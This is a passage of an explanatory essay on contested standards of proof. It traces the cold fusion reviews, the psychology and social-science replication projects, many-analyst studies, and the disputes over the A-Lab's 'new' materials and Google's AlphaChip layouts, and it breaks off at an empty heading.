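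The US Secretary of Energy asked for a review in April 1989. The panel included Richard Garwin, who had been one of Weber's fiercest critics. In July, the Los Angeles Times' *Advisers Urge Halting Federal ‘Cold Fusion’ Research* described the panel's draft report, which already advised against special programmes. The Energy Research Advisory Board's *Cold Fusion Research* (1989), the final version, followed in November. Among groups with published or submitted papers, five had found excess heat and thirteen had not. Panel members visited several laboratories but never saw a cell that was claimed to be producing excess heat at the time.

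The panel did not claim to have disproved cold fusion. *Gatekeeping* (Messinger, Metzler and Price, 2026) reports that the panel's co-chairman, Norman Ramsey, who had just won a Nobel Prize, threatened to resign unless his colleagues added a preamble he had drafted. In it, Ramsey pointed out that believers could dismiss any good experiment that found nothing "as merely not working for unknown reasons". This is the experimenters' regress again. He also pointed out that even one short but genuine episode of cold fusion would be revolutionary. The panel opposed special funding and research centres but was sympathetic to modest support for carefully focused experiments.

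Researchers who had continued the work asked the Department of Energy for another review in 2003. The department recruited eighteen scientists from fields such as nuclear physics, materials science and electrochemistry. Nine assessed a written summary by post, and nine attended a day of presentations. The department's *Report of the Review of Low Energy Nuclear Reactions* (2004) summarises their answers.

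| Question | Reviewers' answers |
|---|---|
| Do the cells produce excess power? | About evenly split |
| How strong is the evidence for nuclear reactions? | Of those who commented, two-thirds found it inconclusive, one was convinced, and the rest were somewhat convinced |
| Does the evidence conclusively demonstrate such reactions? | Most said no, one said yes, and several did not address the question |
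| Should funding agencies consider individual, well-designed proposals? | Nearly all said yes |
| Should the government fund a dedicated programme? | Nobody recommended one |

Half the experts accepted that the cells produced unexplained heat, most rejected the claim that fusion occurred, and nearly all wanted agencies to consider more experiments. These positions are consistent because believing that a cell produces unexplained heat requires less evidence than believing that fusion causes it, and someone who doubts both may still think a good experiment is worth funding. Years earlier, four American and Canadian scientists who had examined the Utah work similarly found evidence of excess heat but no proof that it came from fusion, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *REVIEW PANEL FINDS NO PROOF OF COLD FUSION*.

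The reviewers who doubted the heat in 2004 noted that it was often only a few per cent of the power supplied, so a calibration error could explain it. They added that a cell might give off extra power for a while without producing extra energy over the whole experiment. The proponents' best explanation for the missing neutrons was that cold fusion makes mostly helium-4 and passes its energy to the metal as heat. They reported helium in five of sixteen cells that had produced excess heat. The amounts were close to background levels, and since air contains helium, some reviewers suspected contamination.

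### Looking again

In 2015 Google began funding about thirty researchers to re-examine cold fusion, at a cost of $10 million. *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (2019), published in Nature, reported that they had found no evidence of it. According to Physics World's *‘Cold case’ of cold fusion reopened by Google-funded scientists* (2019), they tested 420 samples of nickel powder, which an Italian group had long claimed could produce excess heat in hydrogen, and none did. They also spent weeks repeating a type of experiment that had reportedly produced tritium, and found no increase in tritium.

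Their work on palladium was less conclusive. Proponents had long said that the effect appears only when the metal holds about 0.875 deuterium atoms for each palladium atom, and the team exceeded that level just twice in several dozen tests. People can at least measure this ratio separately from the heat, though requiring special conditions can look like an excuse for failure. If several laboratories kept palladium above that level for weeks and saw no excess heat, proponents would find the result much harder to dismiss.

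Curtis Berlinguette of the University of British Columbia, one of the leaders of the Google-funded team, later built the Thunderbird Reactor. It fires deuterium ions into a palladium target, where some of them fuse with deuterium already in the metal. The fusion rate rose as deuterium built up in the target, then levelled off (Physics World, *Electrochemical loading boosts deuterium fusion in a palladium target*, 2025). It rose another 15% when the team switched on an electrochemical cell that fed in more deuterium from the other side. The team measured the rate by counting neutrons and did not measure heat (University of British Columbia, *Researchers use electrochemistry to boost nuclear fusion rates*, 2025).

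The Thunderbird Reactor result does not vindicate Fleischmann and Pons, although it appeared in Nature and, like their experiment, involved palladium, heavy water and electrolysis. They claimed that electrolysis alone caused fusion and released useful heat. In the Thunderbird Reactor, fast ions cause the fusion, a method physicists have known since 1934, and electrolysis supplies more nuclei for the ions to hit. The device uses more than ten trillion times as much energy as the fusion releases, according to The New World's *Has the case for fusion gone cold?*.

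In February 2023 ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's agency for high-risk research, also announced $10 million for eight projects to "break the stalemate" (Nuclear News, *ARPA-E picks eight teams to prove—or debunk—low-energy nuclear reactions*, 2023). The agency wanted evidence "convincing to the wider scientific community" (ARPA-E, *Announcement of Teaming Partner List for an upcoming Exploratory Topic*, 2022). It encouraged applicants to prioritise radiation detectors over heat measurements because nuclear physicists were unlikely to accept heat alone. It was sensible to choose a test that sceptics would accept, but that test could miss a process that produced only heat and helium.

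Messinger and colleagues cite an early version of one experiment as a sign that the programme was succeeding. In *Enhanced nuclear fusion in the sub-keV energy regime*, Karahadian, Colborne and colleagues (2026) fired slow deuterium ions at palladium and titanium foils while loading the foils with deuterium by electrolysis. The fusion rate should drop steeply as the ions slow down, but it levelled off below about 2,000 electronvolts. At the lowest energies, it was more than 10¹⁸ times the rate expected for bare nuclei. This ratio is so large mainly because the expected rate is almost zero, and the team says that such reactions are not currently relevant to energy production.

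Another group had seen a similar plateau in palladium. Its paper, *Observation of Thermal Deuteron-Deuteron Fusion in Ion Tracks* (2024), criticises an American experiment on the same two metals because its beam energy was too uncertain, which could exaggerate the metal's effect on fusion. Karahadian and colleagues estimate the spread in their beam energy at about 5% and say this is too small to explain the plateau.

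Both groups are arguing about fusion driven by a beam. When Karahadian and colleagues turned the beam off and left the electrolysis running, which is much closer to what Fleischmann and Pons did, they found no excess protons or neutrons. Proponents can reply that these detectors would miss a reaction that makes only helium-4 and heat, but the experiment does not support the 1989 claim.

### Did the question close too early?

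Messinger and colleagues think it did. They have a stake in the answer, since two of the three belong to a team in the ARPA-E programme. Their most specific complaint is that most of the failed "replications" in 1989 were not really replications, because Fleischmann and Pons had not published enough detail for anyone to copy their work. According to one physicist they cite, the pair said that only 10% to 20% of their electrodes produced excess heat, yet a well-known failed attempt at MIT tested just one electrode. If one electrode in ten works, a single test will miss the effect 90% of the time.

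This is a fair criticism of the MIT test, but it is much weaker against the failures as a whole. Of the thirteen groups in the 1989 review that found no excess heat, six listed how many cells they had run, about fifty in all. If each cell had an independent one-in-ten chance of working, all fifty would fail only about once in 200 tries. Proponents therefore need a shared cause for the failures, such as too little deuterium in the palladium, much as Weber needed a fault that his critics' detectors shared. The 1989 panel looked for such a cause and found no clear difference in materials, cells or operating conditions between the groups that saw heat and those that did not. When a group that saw heat sent its cells or materials to another laboratory, the second laboratory usually could not confirm the effect.

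Proponents can cite one closer replication. The electrochemist Michael McKubre wrote in 2008 that, as far as he knew, only a French team led by Lonchampt had tried to copy the original experiment exactly. That team reported excess heat of up to 150% at the boiling point. If this is right, it is better evidence than an improvised attempt, but still evidence of heat alone, from one laboratory.

Messinger and colleagues also argue that the panels ignored the harm of wrongly rejecting cold fusion. They draw on the philosopher Heather Douglas, who points out that emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack. They say that because a cheap, clean source of energy would be so valuable, the panels should have asked whether there was convincing evidence against cold fusion as well as for it. Steven Koonin, who served on the 1989 panel, put the opposite view in Physics Today's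 *DOE Warms to Cold Fusion* (2004): "extraordinary claims demand a very high standard of proof".

Both principles are reasonable, because they apply to different decisions. A large possible benefit is a reason to pay for another test, but it doesn't make the claim more likely to be true. It also can't justify unlimited testing, since anyone can promise free energy. Allen Bard, another member of the 1989 panel, suggested a useful condition for taking renewed claims seriously: ten times as much heat, with some understanding of it, would be interesting, but merely reproducing the old results would not be enough. Most of the 2004 reviewers noted that the effect had not grown in over a decade of work.

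Both panels treated the decisions separately, rejecting the evidence while leaving room for individual experiments. In practice, the field's reputation greatly reduced that room. The MIT theorist Peter Hagelstein said in 2004 that there was "pretty much no possibility for funding" and no chance of getting published. By 1994, the Caltech physicist David Goodstein had already noticed that outsiders no longer examined the work and that insiders were reluctant to criticise each other because they felt under siege. As a result, he thought, "crackpots flourish". In 2004, many reviewers complained of poor experimental design and documentation. The field's exclusion had probably made its evidence worse, which gave other scientists more reason to ignore it.

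Closure also saved a lot of money and effort. The 1989 panel estimated that Americans had already spent several tens of millions of dollars on cold fusion experiments in about seven months. In December 1989, Physics Today reported that the president of the University of Utah had asked Congress for $25 million to $40 million towards a $100 million institute. The later programmes from Google and ARPA-E cost about $10 million each and produced useful physics, though not the effect Fleischmann and Pons claimed. Agencies could have paid for experiments on that scale in the 1990s without building the institute. If cold fusion isn't real, the main losses from closure were damaged careers and slower research on how hydrogen behaves in metals. If it is real, closure may have delayed a new source of energy by decades.

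## Who decides whether a replication has succeeded?

A replication tests a claim again with new data, while a reproduction only repeats the calculation on the original data. To settle a dispute by replication, someone has to decide whether the new experiment tests the same claim and then whether its result agrees with the old one, and experts have disagreed about both. Supporters of cold fusion said that most of the failed experiments of 1989 did not count as replications, and psychologists later had the same argument over a set of a hundred experiments.

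The argument grew out of the replication crisis, the realisation from about 2010 onwards that many published findings do not hold up when other researchers test them again. In 2005 the epidemiologist John Ioannidis estimated from a theoretical model that more than half of research results are false. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reports that two industrial laboratories later tried to repeat landmark findings in cell biology and succeeded with only 11% and 25% of them. The laboratories gave no details of the studies or their methods, so nobody could tell why the other attempts had failed.

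One likely cause is that journals prefer positive results. Most fields call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. Suppose a memory exercise really raises test scores by 2 points, but researchers test it on groups so small that each estimate has a margin of error of 5 points. A favourable estimate is then significant only if it exceeds 5 points. If journals print only significant results, every favourable estimate in print will be more than two and a half times the true effect, even if nobody cheats. Researchers make this worse when they try several analyses and report one that gives a significant result, as Weber's critics suspected him of doing.

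### One hundred psychology findings

The Open Science Collaboration, a group of 270 researchers, tried to replicate a hundred studies from the 2008 issues of three leading psychology journals. Each team asked the original authors for their materials, invited them to review the design, and registered its plan publicly before running the experiment. Of the hundred original studies, 97 had reported positive findings. If all 97 findings had been true and accurately measured, about 89 should have been significant again, but only 35 were.

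The Collaboration knew of no single standard for judging a replication, so it reported several.

| Criterion | Successes |
|---|---|
| The new result is significant and in the same direction | 35 of 97 (36%) |
| The replicators say that they replicated the effect | 39 of 100 (39%) |
| The original effect falls inside the new 95% confidence interval | 45 of 95 (47%) |
| The old and new data together show a significant effect | 51 of 75 (68%) |

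A 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus its margin of error, calculated by a method that captures the true value 95% of the time. The totals differ because the Collaboration could not apply every criterion to every study.

The memory exercise shows how different criteria can lead to different conclusions about the same replication. Suppose the original researchers reported a gain of 6 points, with an interval from 1 to 11, and three other teams try to replicate it with groups of different sizes.

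| Replication | Gain, with 95% interval | Significant? | Is 6 inside the new interval? | Combined gain, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 2 (0.5 to 3.5) | Yes | No | 2.3 (0.9 to 3.8) |
| Medium | 2.5 (−1.5 to 6.5) | No | Yes | 3.9 (0.7 to 7.0) |
| Tiny | 0 (−10 to 10) | No | Yes | 4.8 (0.3 to 9.3) |

To combine two studies, statisticians give each a weight of 1/m², where m is its margin of error, so that precise studies count for more. For the large replication, the combined gain is

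(6/5² + 2/1.5²) ÷ (1/5² + 1/1.5²) ≈ 2.3,

with a margin of error of 1 ÷ √(1/5² + 1/1.5²) ≈ 1.4.

The large replication is the most informative of the three. It shows that the exercise works but that the original researchers overstated the gain, so it passes the significance test and fails the interval test. The tiny replication found no gain, yet it passes two of the three tests because its interval is wide enough to include almost any effect. Combining the data also makes it too easy to declare success if journals filter out negative results, because the combined estimate includes the inflated original. The Collaboration gave this warning about its 68% figure.

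The effects were smaller in the replications, whichever criterion for success one prefers. The average correlation fell from 0.40 to 0.20, where 1 is a perfect correlation, and 83% of the replications found a weaker effect than the original. Findings with stronger original evidence were more likely to replicate. Of those that chance would produce less than once in a thousand tries, 63% were significant again, compared with 18% of those that had only just met the 5% threshold. The teams' expertise made little difference. The Collaboration still said it had not established that any of the hundred effects was true or false, since a single study can rarely do that.

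### Did they test the same claim?

Gilbert, King and colleagues (2016) thought many of the replications were too different from the originals, and gave six examples in *Comment on “Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science”*. In one, the original researchers asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, while the replicators asked Americans to imagine the consequences of a honeymoon. In another, the original researchers mailed a charity appeal to Koreans, while the replicators sent 771,408 emails to people all over the world and got almost no responses.

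Such changes should produce some failures even when the original finding is true, so Gilbert and colleagues estimated how many. They used the Many Labs project, in which 36 laboratories had each tried to replicate the same 16 findings. They treated each laboratory's result in turn as the "original" and found that only 65.5% of the others fell inside its confidence interval. They therefore expected about 34 of the Collaboration's hundred replications to fail even if every original effect was real. They also pointed out that Many Labs had replicated 85% of its findings by pooling all the laboratories' data. The rate would have been 34% if Many Labs had used one laboratory at a time, as the Collaboration did.

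Anderson, Bahník and colleagues (2016) replied for the Collaboration in *Response to Comment on “Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science”*. They noted that Many Labs had used a small, hand-picked set of findings, and that a similar project, Many Labs 3, had replicated only 30% of its findings with pooled data. Their best argument concerned the direction of the failures. If laboratories differ at random, some should find stronger effects than the original and some weaker. This happened in Many Labs, where the second laboratory found a larger effect in about half of the "failures" that Gilbert and colleagues had counted. Only 5% of the Collaboration's replications found a clearly larger effect than the original, which is too lopsided for random differences between laboratories to explain.

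Gilbert and colleagues argued that badly matched procedures mostly weaken effects. As evidence, they noted that 59.7% of replications succeeded when the original authors had endorsed the plan, compared with 15.4% when they had not. But authors who doubted their own finding may have been less willing to endorse a test of it. Anderson and colleagues added that 18 of the authors counted as not endorsing had never answered, while 11 had raised concerns. They also reported that the original authors had recommended or endorsed three of the six changes that Gilbert and colleagues complained about, and that a fourth change was made in a study that replicated successfully.

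Anderson and colleagues suggested revising the plans that had lacked endorsement and running the experiments again. *Many Labs 5* (Ebersole, Mathur et al., 2020) did this for ten studies whose original authors had objected beforehand. Experts reviewed the revised plans, and several laboratories then ran both the old and the new versions on much larger samples. The revisions barely changed the results, with a median correlation of 0.04 under the old plans and 0.05 under the new ones, compared with 0.37 in the original studies. Ten studies are not enough to draw conclusions about all hundred, but these were among the ones that Gilbert and colleagues' explanation should have fit best.

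Much of this argument depended on the confidence interval test, which may have been a poor criterion. Lakens (2016), a psychologist who writes about statistical methods, called the Collaboration's use of it "probably a mistake". He thought the resulting figure was nearly impossible to interpret because nobody has a reliable benchmark for it. Asked how many replications should have failed by chance alone, he answered 42, then added that nobody can know. The two sides also described the Collaboration's position differently. Anderson and colleagues had written that both optimistic and pessimistic conclusions were possible and "neither are yet warranted". Gilbert, King and colleagues, in *A Response to the Reply to Our Technical Comment*, said they were delighted that the Collaboration saw no grounds for pessimism.

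No replication copies the original study exactly, so people can always question whether it tests the same claim. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that showed people material about President Obama. Someone repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on whether the original claim was about Obama, sitting presidents or national leaders, and the original paper may not make that clear. Calling a new study a replication therefore commits the researcher to a theory about which details matter. That theory can be wrong, but someone defending the original claim can also respond to every failed replication by inventing a new detail that matters. Asking the original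 researchers to approve the design beforehand, as the Collaboration did, at least makes it harder for them to disown the result.

### Thirteen criteria

Tyner and colleagues reported part of SCORE, a programme funded by the US military's research agency, DARPA. SCORE involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). Replication teams tested 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in fields from economics to education. Tyner and colleagues judged the results by thirteen criteria, including these eight.

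| Criterion | Papers that replicated |
|---|---|
| The old and new data together show a significant effect | 75% |
| The new effect is not clearly smaller than one the original study had a one-in-three chance of detecting | 69% |
| The new result falls within the range expected from the uncertainty in both studies | 51% |
| The replicators or project coordinators judge that it replicated | 51% |
| The new result is significant, with the same pattern | 49% |
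| The new result falls inside the original confidence interval | 39% |
| The new data favour an effect over no effect by more than ten to one | 35% |
| The original effect falls inside the new confidence interval | 29% |

The samples vary from 108 to 164 papers because some criteria need statistics that not every study provides, but this explains only part of the spread in replication rates. Defenders of social science can cite these experiments to say that three-quarters of its findings replicate, and critics can cite the same ones to say that fewer than a third do.

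Asking the researchers for their own judgement still requires them to choose a criterion. Nobody told the SCORE judges how to decide, but their answers correlated at 0.98 with statistical significance. They had apparently applied the usual significance threshold and reported the result as their opinion. An overseer who asks an expert or an AI reviewer only whether a result replicated may likewise get an answer based on the field's usual test.

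*Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science* (Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, 2025) reported on 47 experiments that used three common laboratory methods. Between 15% and 45% replicated, depending on which of five criteria was used. The Initiative had fixed its criteria in advance, so no one could choose the most flattering one afterwards, but the criteria still gave different results. A reviewer for eLife objected that testing one experiment from each article, out of context, does little to resolve uncertainties within a particular field.

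The sensible criterion for a successful replication depends on how the result will be used. A hospital deciding whether to pay for another drug trial mostly needs to know whether there is any effect, so statistical significance may be enough. A regulator weighing the benefit against side effects needs to know the size of the effect, and should worry if the new estimate is a third of the old one. For an AI system's claims, the overseer should name the criterion before the replication starts. Otherwise, a developer with an interest in the result can choose the criterion after seeing the data.

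Even a result that passes all thirteen may not mean what its authors think. Tyner and colleagues point out that an original study and its replication can share the same faulty measure. In the imaginary drug trial, a second group of hospitals might well find that the protein again rose 30% less in treated patients. The specialists who consider the protein to be debris would accept that result and still deny that the drug protects nerve cells.

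### One dataset, many analysts

Replications differ in their results partly because they use new participants. In a many-analyst study, independent analysts test one hypothesis on one dataset, so any disagreement must come from the analysts.

In the best-known example, *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a significant effect and nine did not. Estimates of darker-skinned players' odds of a red card ranged from slightly lower than those of lighter-skinned players to nearly three times as high, with a median of 1.31 times.

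The teams had faced several choices with two or more defensible options. Defenders may foul more than strikers, for instance, so a team could compare only players in the same position. But if prejudice affects which position a player gets, that comparison could hide part of the effect the team was looking for. The teams also had to decide which statistical model to use and how to treat a player who met the same referee many times. They used 21 combinations of background variables. Ten choices with two options each would allow 1,024 analyses.

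Auspurg and Brüderl (2021), in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, reanalysed the red-card data and attributed the disagreement more to the question than to the analysts. "Are referees more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players?" could mean whether such players get more red cards overall, or whether a referee would treat two players differently if they differed only in skin colour. When they fixed one precise meaning, the results fell within a narrow range. Much of the dispute was therefore about what the claim meant, which an overseer can often settle before anyone analyses the data.

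Precise wording may not always be enough. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in a paper on what they call a "hidden universe of uncertainty", gave 73 teams international survey data and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams ran more than 1,200 statistical models. Immigration clearly reduced support in about 25% of the models and increased it in about 17%, while the rest showed no clear effect. Teams had to choose which countries and years to include, and whether to measure the number of immigrants already in a country or the recent change in that number. Breznau and colleagues recorded over a hundred such decisions, but these explained less than 5% of the variation in the results. The results seem to have varied because small choices interacted in ways that were hard to trace.

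Breznau and colleagues reported that the analysts' expertise and prior beliefs also explained very little of the spread in results. But George Borjas, an economist who studies immigration, later reanalysed the experiment with Breznau. In *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration* (2024), they found that teams who favoured immigration tended to report that it had more positive effects on support for social programmes, and that teams who opposed it reported more negative ones. These teams had made different analytical choices, and other participants gave lower ratings to the methods of teams with strong views on either side. Beliefs can therefore explain part of a spread that looks like noise, provided someone asks the analysts for their views before they start.

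A finance study offers clearer evidence that checking helps. In *Nonstandard Errors* (Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues, 2024), 164 teams tested the same six hypotheses on the same records of trading in European stock futures. The spread between teams' results was about as large as the uncertainty from the limited sample, and the teams underestimated this spread. It was smaller among analyses that reviewers rated highly or that others could reproduce from the team's code, and it shrank as teams received peer feedback. The feedback may have corrected errors, drawn teams towards the same conventions, or both, and we can't tell which from their agreement alone.

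All three groups chose their datasets for the exercise, perhaps because they expected disagreement. SCORE therefore tried a more ordinary sample. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues (2026) chose 100 published studies and gave the data for one claim from each to at least five analysts. They had first dropped studies whose results they could not reproduce by following the published method, which should have removed most simple calculation errors.

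The 457 analysts produced 504 reanalyses, of which 74% supported the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. The estimates varied more than the conclusions. Only 34% of the new estimates came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original, and 57% came within 0.20. Experiments held up better than observational studies, as one would expect, since an experimenter settles many of the analytical choices by controlling who gets which treatment.

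Analysts who rated their own statistical expertise more highly were no more likely to agree with the original conclusion. Reanalyses that other experts rated high-quality supported it slightly less often than those rated medium-quality. Aczel and colleagues caution that this difference could be noise, but it is consistent with analysts having several defensible choices. Expertise helps an analyst avoid indefensible choices but doesn't settle which defensible one to make, and a more skilled analyst may know of more options.

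An overseer who asks one expert to reanalyse an AI agent's data should therefore give the answer limited weight. About a quarter of Aczel and colleagues' reanalyses failed to support a published claim, often with no sign that either the original analyst or the new one had made a mistake. Asking several analysts reveals more, and AI agents can run hundreds of reanalyses at little cost. But the overseer still has to decide how much agreement to require, because most analysts supported the claim for 80% of the claims in that project, while all of them did for only 34%.

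## What has happened when AI-made discoveries met a disputed standard of proof?

AI systems have produced discoveries that qualified experts refuse to accept. In 2021 Google researchers announced that their software could arrange the parts of a computer chip at least as well as human engineers. In 2023 a robotic laboratory in Berkeley reported making 41 new materials. Nature published both papers, and specialists soon challenged them.

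### Forty-one new materials

The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, uses robots to make inorganic powders and software to decide what to try next. For *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) chose target compounds that calculations predicted to be stable, or very nearly so, and that the main database of known crystals did not list. Machine-learning models trained on published recipes proposed which powders to mix and how hot to bake them. Robots mixed and baked the powders, ground up the product and put it in an X-ray machine. If the target made up no more than half of the product, another algorithm suggested a new recipe.

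A crystal scatters X-rays into a pattern of peaks that depends on how its atoms are arranged. In a technique called Rietveld refinement, chemists identify a powder by adjusting a model of a crystal until its calculated pattern fits the measured one. The A-Lab's software did this automatically. After 17 days, the team announced 41 new compounds from 58 targets.

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, objected within days, according to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*. He and Leslie Schoop of Princeton then went through the data with several colleagues. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They found at least one of four problems in 35 of the 36 compounds the A-Lab team had classed as full successes.

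| Problem | Compounds affected, of 36 |
|---|---|
| The model fits the X-ray data too badly to be relied on | 18 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the one it had predicted | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are in the predicted order, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| The compound was already in the database of known crystals | 3 |

The most common problem is that the calculations give every atom a definite place, while in real crystals similar atoms often share a set of places at random. For an oxide of magnesium and nickel, the calculation had the two metals alternating in a regular pattern, but chemists had studied the random version for many years. The ordered crystal should produce an extra X-ray peak near 21 degrees, and the A-Lab's sample had none. For a compound containing magnesium and copper, the peak that would indicate order would have been at 9.3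 degrees, but the A-Lab's scans started at 10. Five other samples were probably relatives of Naples Yellow, a pigment known to the ancient Egyptians. In three of those, the relevant metals scatter X-rays so similarly that X-ray scans could hardly reveal their order.

The two sides applied different standards. For the A-Lab's team, a synthesis succeeded if most of the product matched the target, in either ordered or partly disordered form. Leeman and colleagues thought a good match was not enough, because chemists already know so many materials that one of them, or a mixture, may match just as well. They wanted evidence that the new compound explained the pattern better than known ones did. They also wanted purer samples and a separate measurement of their elements. By their count, the A-Lab had made three of its 58 targets as predicted, and other chemists had already reported all three.

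Gerbrand Ceder, one of the team's leaders, agreed that a human could analyse the X-ray data better, but wrote in December 2023 that "it was our objective to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve" (Chemistry World, 2024). This is a reasonable defence of the A-Lab as a demonstration of automation, but it doesn't support the claim that the materials were new.

In a 2026 *Author Correction* in *Nature*, Szymanski and colleagues removed the word "novel" from their paper's original title, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. They explained that they had meant "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They had also reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand, and reviewers had checked this work. They removed one compound because it had been in the software's training data by mistake, and judged four others inconclusive, which left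 36 successes from 57 targets.

In the new analysis, the team adopted part of the critics' standard by checking whether known materials could explain each pattern. They reported that they could not fit any of the 36 patterns satisfactorily without including the target. But they still counted a disordered version of the target as the target. If the A-Lab made a disordered oxide that chemists have known since the 1980s, the team counts it as a success in the corrected paper, while Leeman and colleagues count it as a rediscovery. These judgments are compatible because the A-Lab can succeed in making its target even if someone has made the material before.

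This dispute contains all four kinds of disagreement that could divide the specialists over the drug trial. People disagreed about what "new" meant, whether X-rays could measure atomic order, how strongly the evidence favored the target over a mixture of known compounds, and whether a half-pure sample with no chemical analysis was enough. There were also plain errors, such as models that missed large peaks. The correction mainly settled the meaning of "new", which the authors could do by rewording, but it did not change what X-rays can reveal about a powder.

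In November 2026, *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues) still described the A-Lab's success rate as disputed. The survey *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) accepts that the A-Lab ran its experiments automatically and follows the correction on what the lab made.

Di Gianluca and colleagues also tried to make 34 predicted compounds themselves. They counted a success only if the predicted ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before, and three compounds clearly passed. Counting known compounds and disordered versions too, roughly as the A-Lab's team did, would raise the total to as many as 16. Only a later, more thorough literature search showed them that another three compounds they had made were already known. One was in the database of known crystals but was labelled "theoretical" in the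 database of predictions. An overseer therefore can't treat a compound's absence from a database as proof that it is new, whether a robot or a chemist did the search.

### Google's chip layouts

A chip can contain hundreds of large blocks, many of them memory, and designers have to decide where each one goes. A poor layout needs longer wires, which can slow the chip and waste power. In their 2021 paper, Google's researchers wrote that their system, now called AlphaChip, took less than six hours to produce layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". They also reported that it beat older software, including simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes to a layout and keeps those that help. Early on, annealing also keeps some changes that don't help, to avoid getting stuck on a mediocre layout.

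AlphaChip learns by trial and error. It places the blocks one by one and then receives a score. Wiring up every trial layout in full would be slow, so the score is a proxy calculated from a rough version:

cost = wire length + ½ × density + ½ × congestion,

where each term is on a standard scale and a lower cost is better. (The weights can vary.)

Critics inside Google argued in 2022 that a well-built annealing program did better than AlphaChip. Google declined to publish their paper after an internal committee decided that its experiments did not support its conclusions. In 2023, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, published their own test, which also favoured annealing and human designers.

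Three of the AlphaChip researchers, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* that the San Diego group had tested a crippled version. AlphaChip is supposed to practise on other chips before it sees a new one (pre-training), and the group had skipped this step. The researchers compared this to judging AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, before it had ever seen a game. They also denied an accusation of misconduct from Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher who had reviewed the critical studies. By their account, Nature investigated and concluded that little in the original AlphaChip paper needed correcting. The journal published an addendum in September 2024.

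Supporters of cold fusion had likewise said that failed experiments lacked the right conditions. AlphaChip's conditions were easier to meet because Google had by then released a pre-trained model. Cheng and colleagues reran the comparison in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, whose journal version appeared in 2025.

| Objection to the first test | What the critics changed | What remains in dispute |
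|---|---|---|
| No pre-training | They used Google's released model, which had practised on 20 blocks from Google's own chips | Their attempts to pre-train a model themselves gave worse layouts and sometimes failed |
| Too little computing power | They ran 256 programs to gather experience, up from 26 | Google ran 512, which the critics think affects only speed |
| Training stopped too early | They allowed 400 rounds, twice the number Google suggested | Some runs still failed to settle on a solution |
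| Outdated chip technology | They added designs in 7-nanometre technology | The blocks in Google's own products remain secret |

The critics also improved their annealing program. On the one modern test block Google had made public, annealing reached a cost of 0.750 and pre-trained AlphaChip 0.761. Google's own published run had a higher cost, 0.787, so the critics had evidently trained AlphaChip properly this time. They then tested three other designs, each in three chip technologies. Annealing had a lower cost than AlphaChip in six of the nine cases and shorter wires in seven, but AlphaChip's layouts had less total timing delay in most cases. Human experts beat AlphaChip in five of the six cases with large designs. In one of these, AlphaChip used about 21,500 processor-hours and annealing about 900, counting each graphics processor as ten ordinary ones.

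These results count heavily against the claim that AlphaChip matches or beats people "in all key metrics", at least for the version that outsiders can use. Whether it beats annealing depends partly on whether wiring or timing matters more, just as the number of successful replications in psychology depended on the criterion for success.

The two sides also disagree about whether the cost is a good measure of a layout. Cheng and colleagues took 30 low-cost layouts of one design, used commercial software to wire them fully, and compared their ranking by cost with their rankings by final wire length and worst timing delay. Kendall's correlation was 0.40 for wire length and 0.05 for timing. This means that in a random pair of these layouts, where chance would give 50%, the one with the lower cost has shorter wires about 70% of the time and better timing about 53% of the time.

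Goldie and colleagues had answered an earlier version of this criticism by saying that AI developers often train on weak proxies, as when language models learn by guessing the next word. They also objected that the critics had considered only layouts with good scores, which does tend to weaken a correlation. But an engineer choosing between good layouts faces the same narrow range. The criticism also applies to the critics' own result, since annealing's better score predicts timing no better than AlphaChip's. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) concedes that a formula for expert-level quality is hard to write, because power delivery, electrical characteristics and many other factors also matter. It proposes learning the score from expert layouts.

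Google's best evidence is that it uses AlphaChip in its own products. It put 10 AlphaChip layouts into one generation of its AI chips, 15 into the next and 25 into the one after that. Goldie and colleagues say that Google would hardly weaken a multi-billion-dollar project to protect a research paper. They also report that in a blind comparison on 20 blocks, AlphaChip beat one commercial program 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, with the rest tied. This is good evidence that the layouts were useful to Google, but weaker evidence that the method beats a strong annealing program. Outsiders can't check this evidence because the designs are secret and software licences forbid publishing such comparisons.

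The disagreement is now mostly about how much evidence is enough and who should provide it. Goldie and colleagues count a replication by another team at Google and years of use as evidence. Cheng and colleagues want a result that outsiders can reproduce with public code and data, and as of November 2025 they knew of no published result that met this standard. Each side says the other has withheld files. Physicists could resolve much of the argument over LIGO's noise because LIGO had released its data, but Google is unlikely to publish the designs of its latest chips. The 2021 paper, with its addendum, and the critics' result both still stand.

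### When the answer key is wrong

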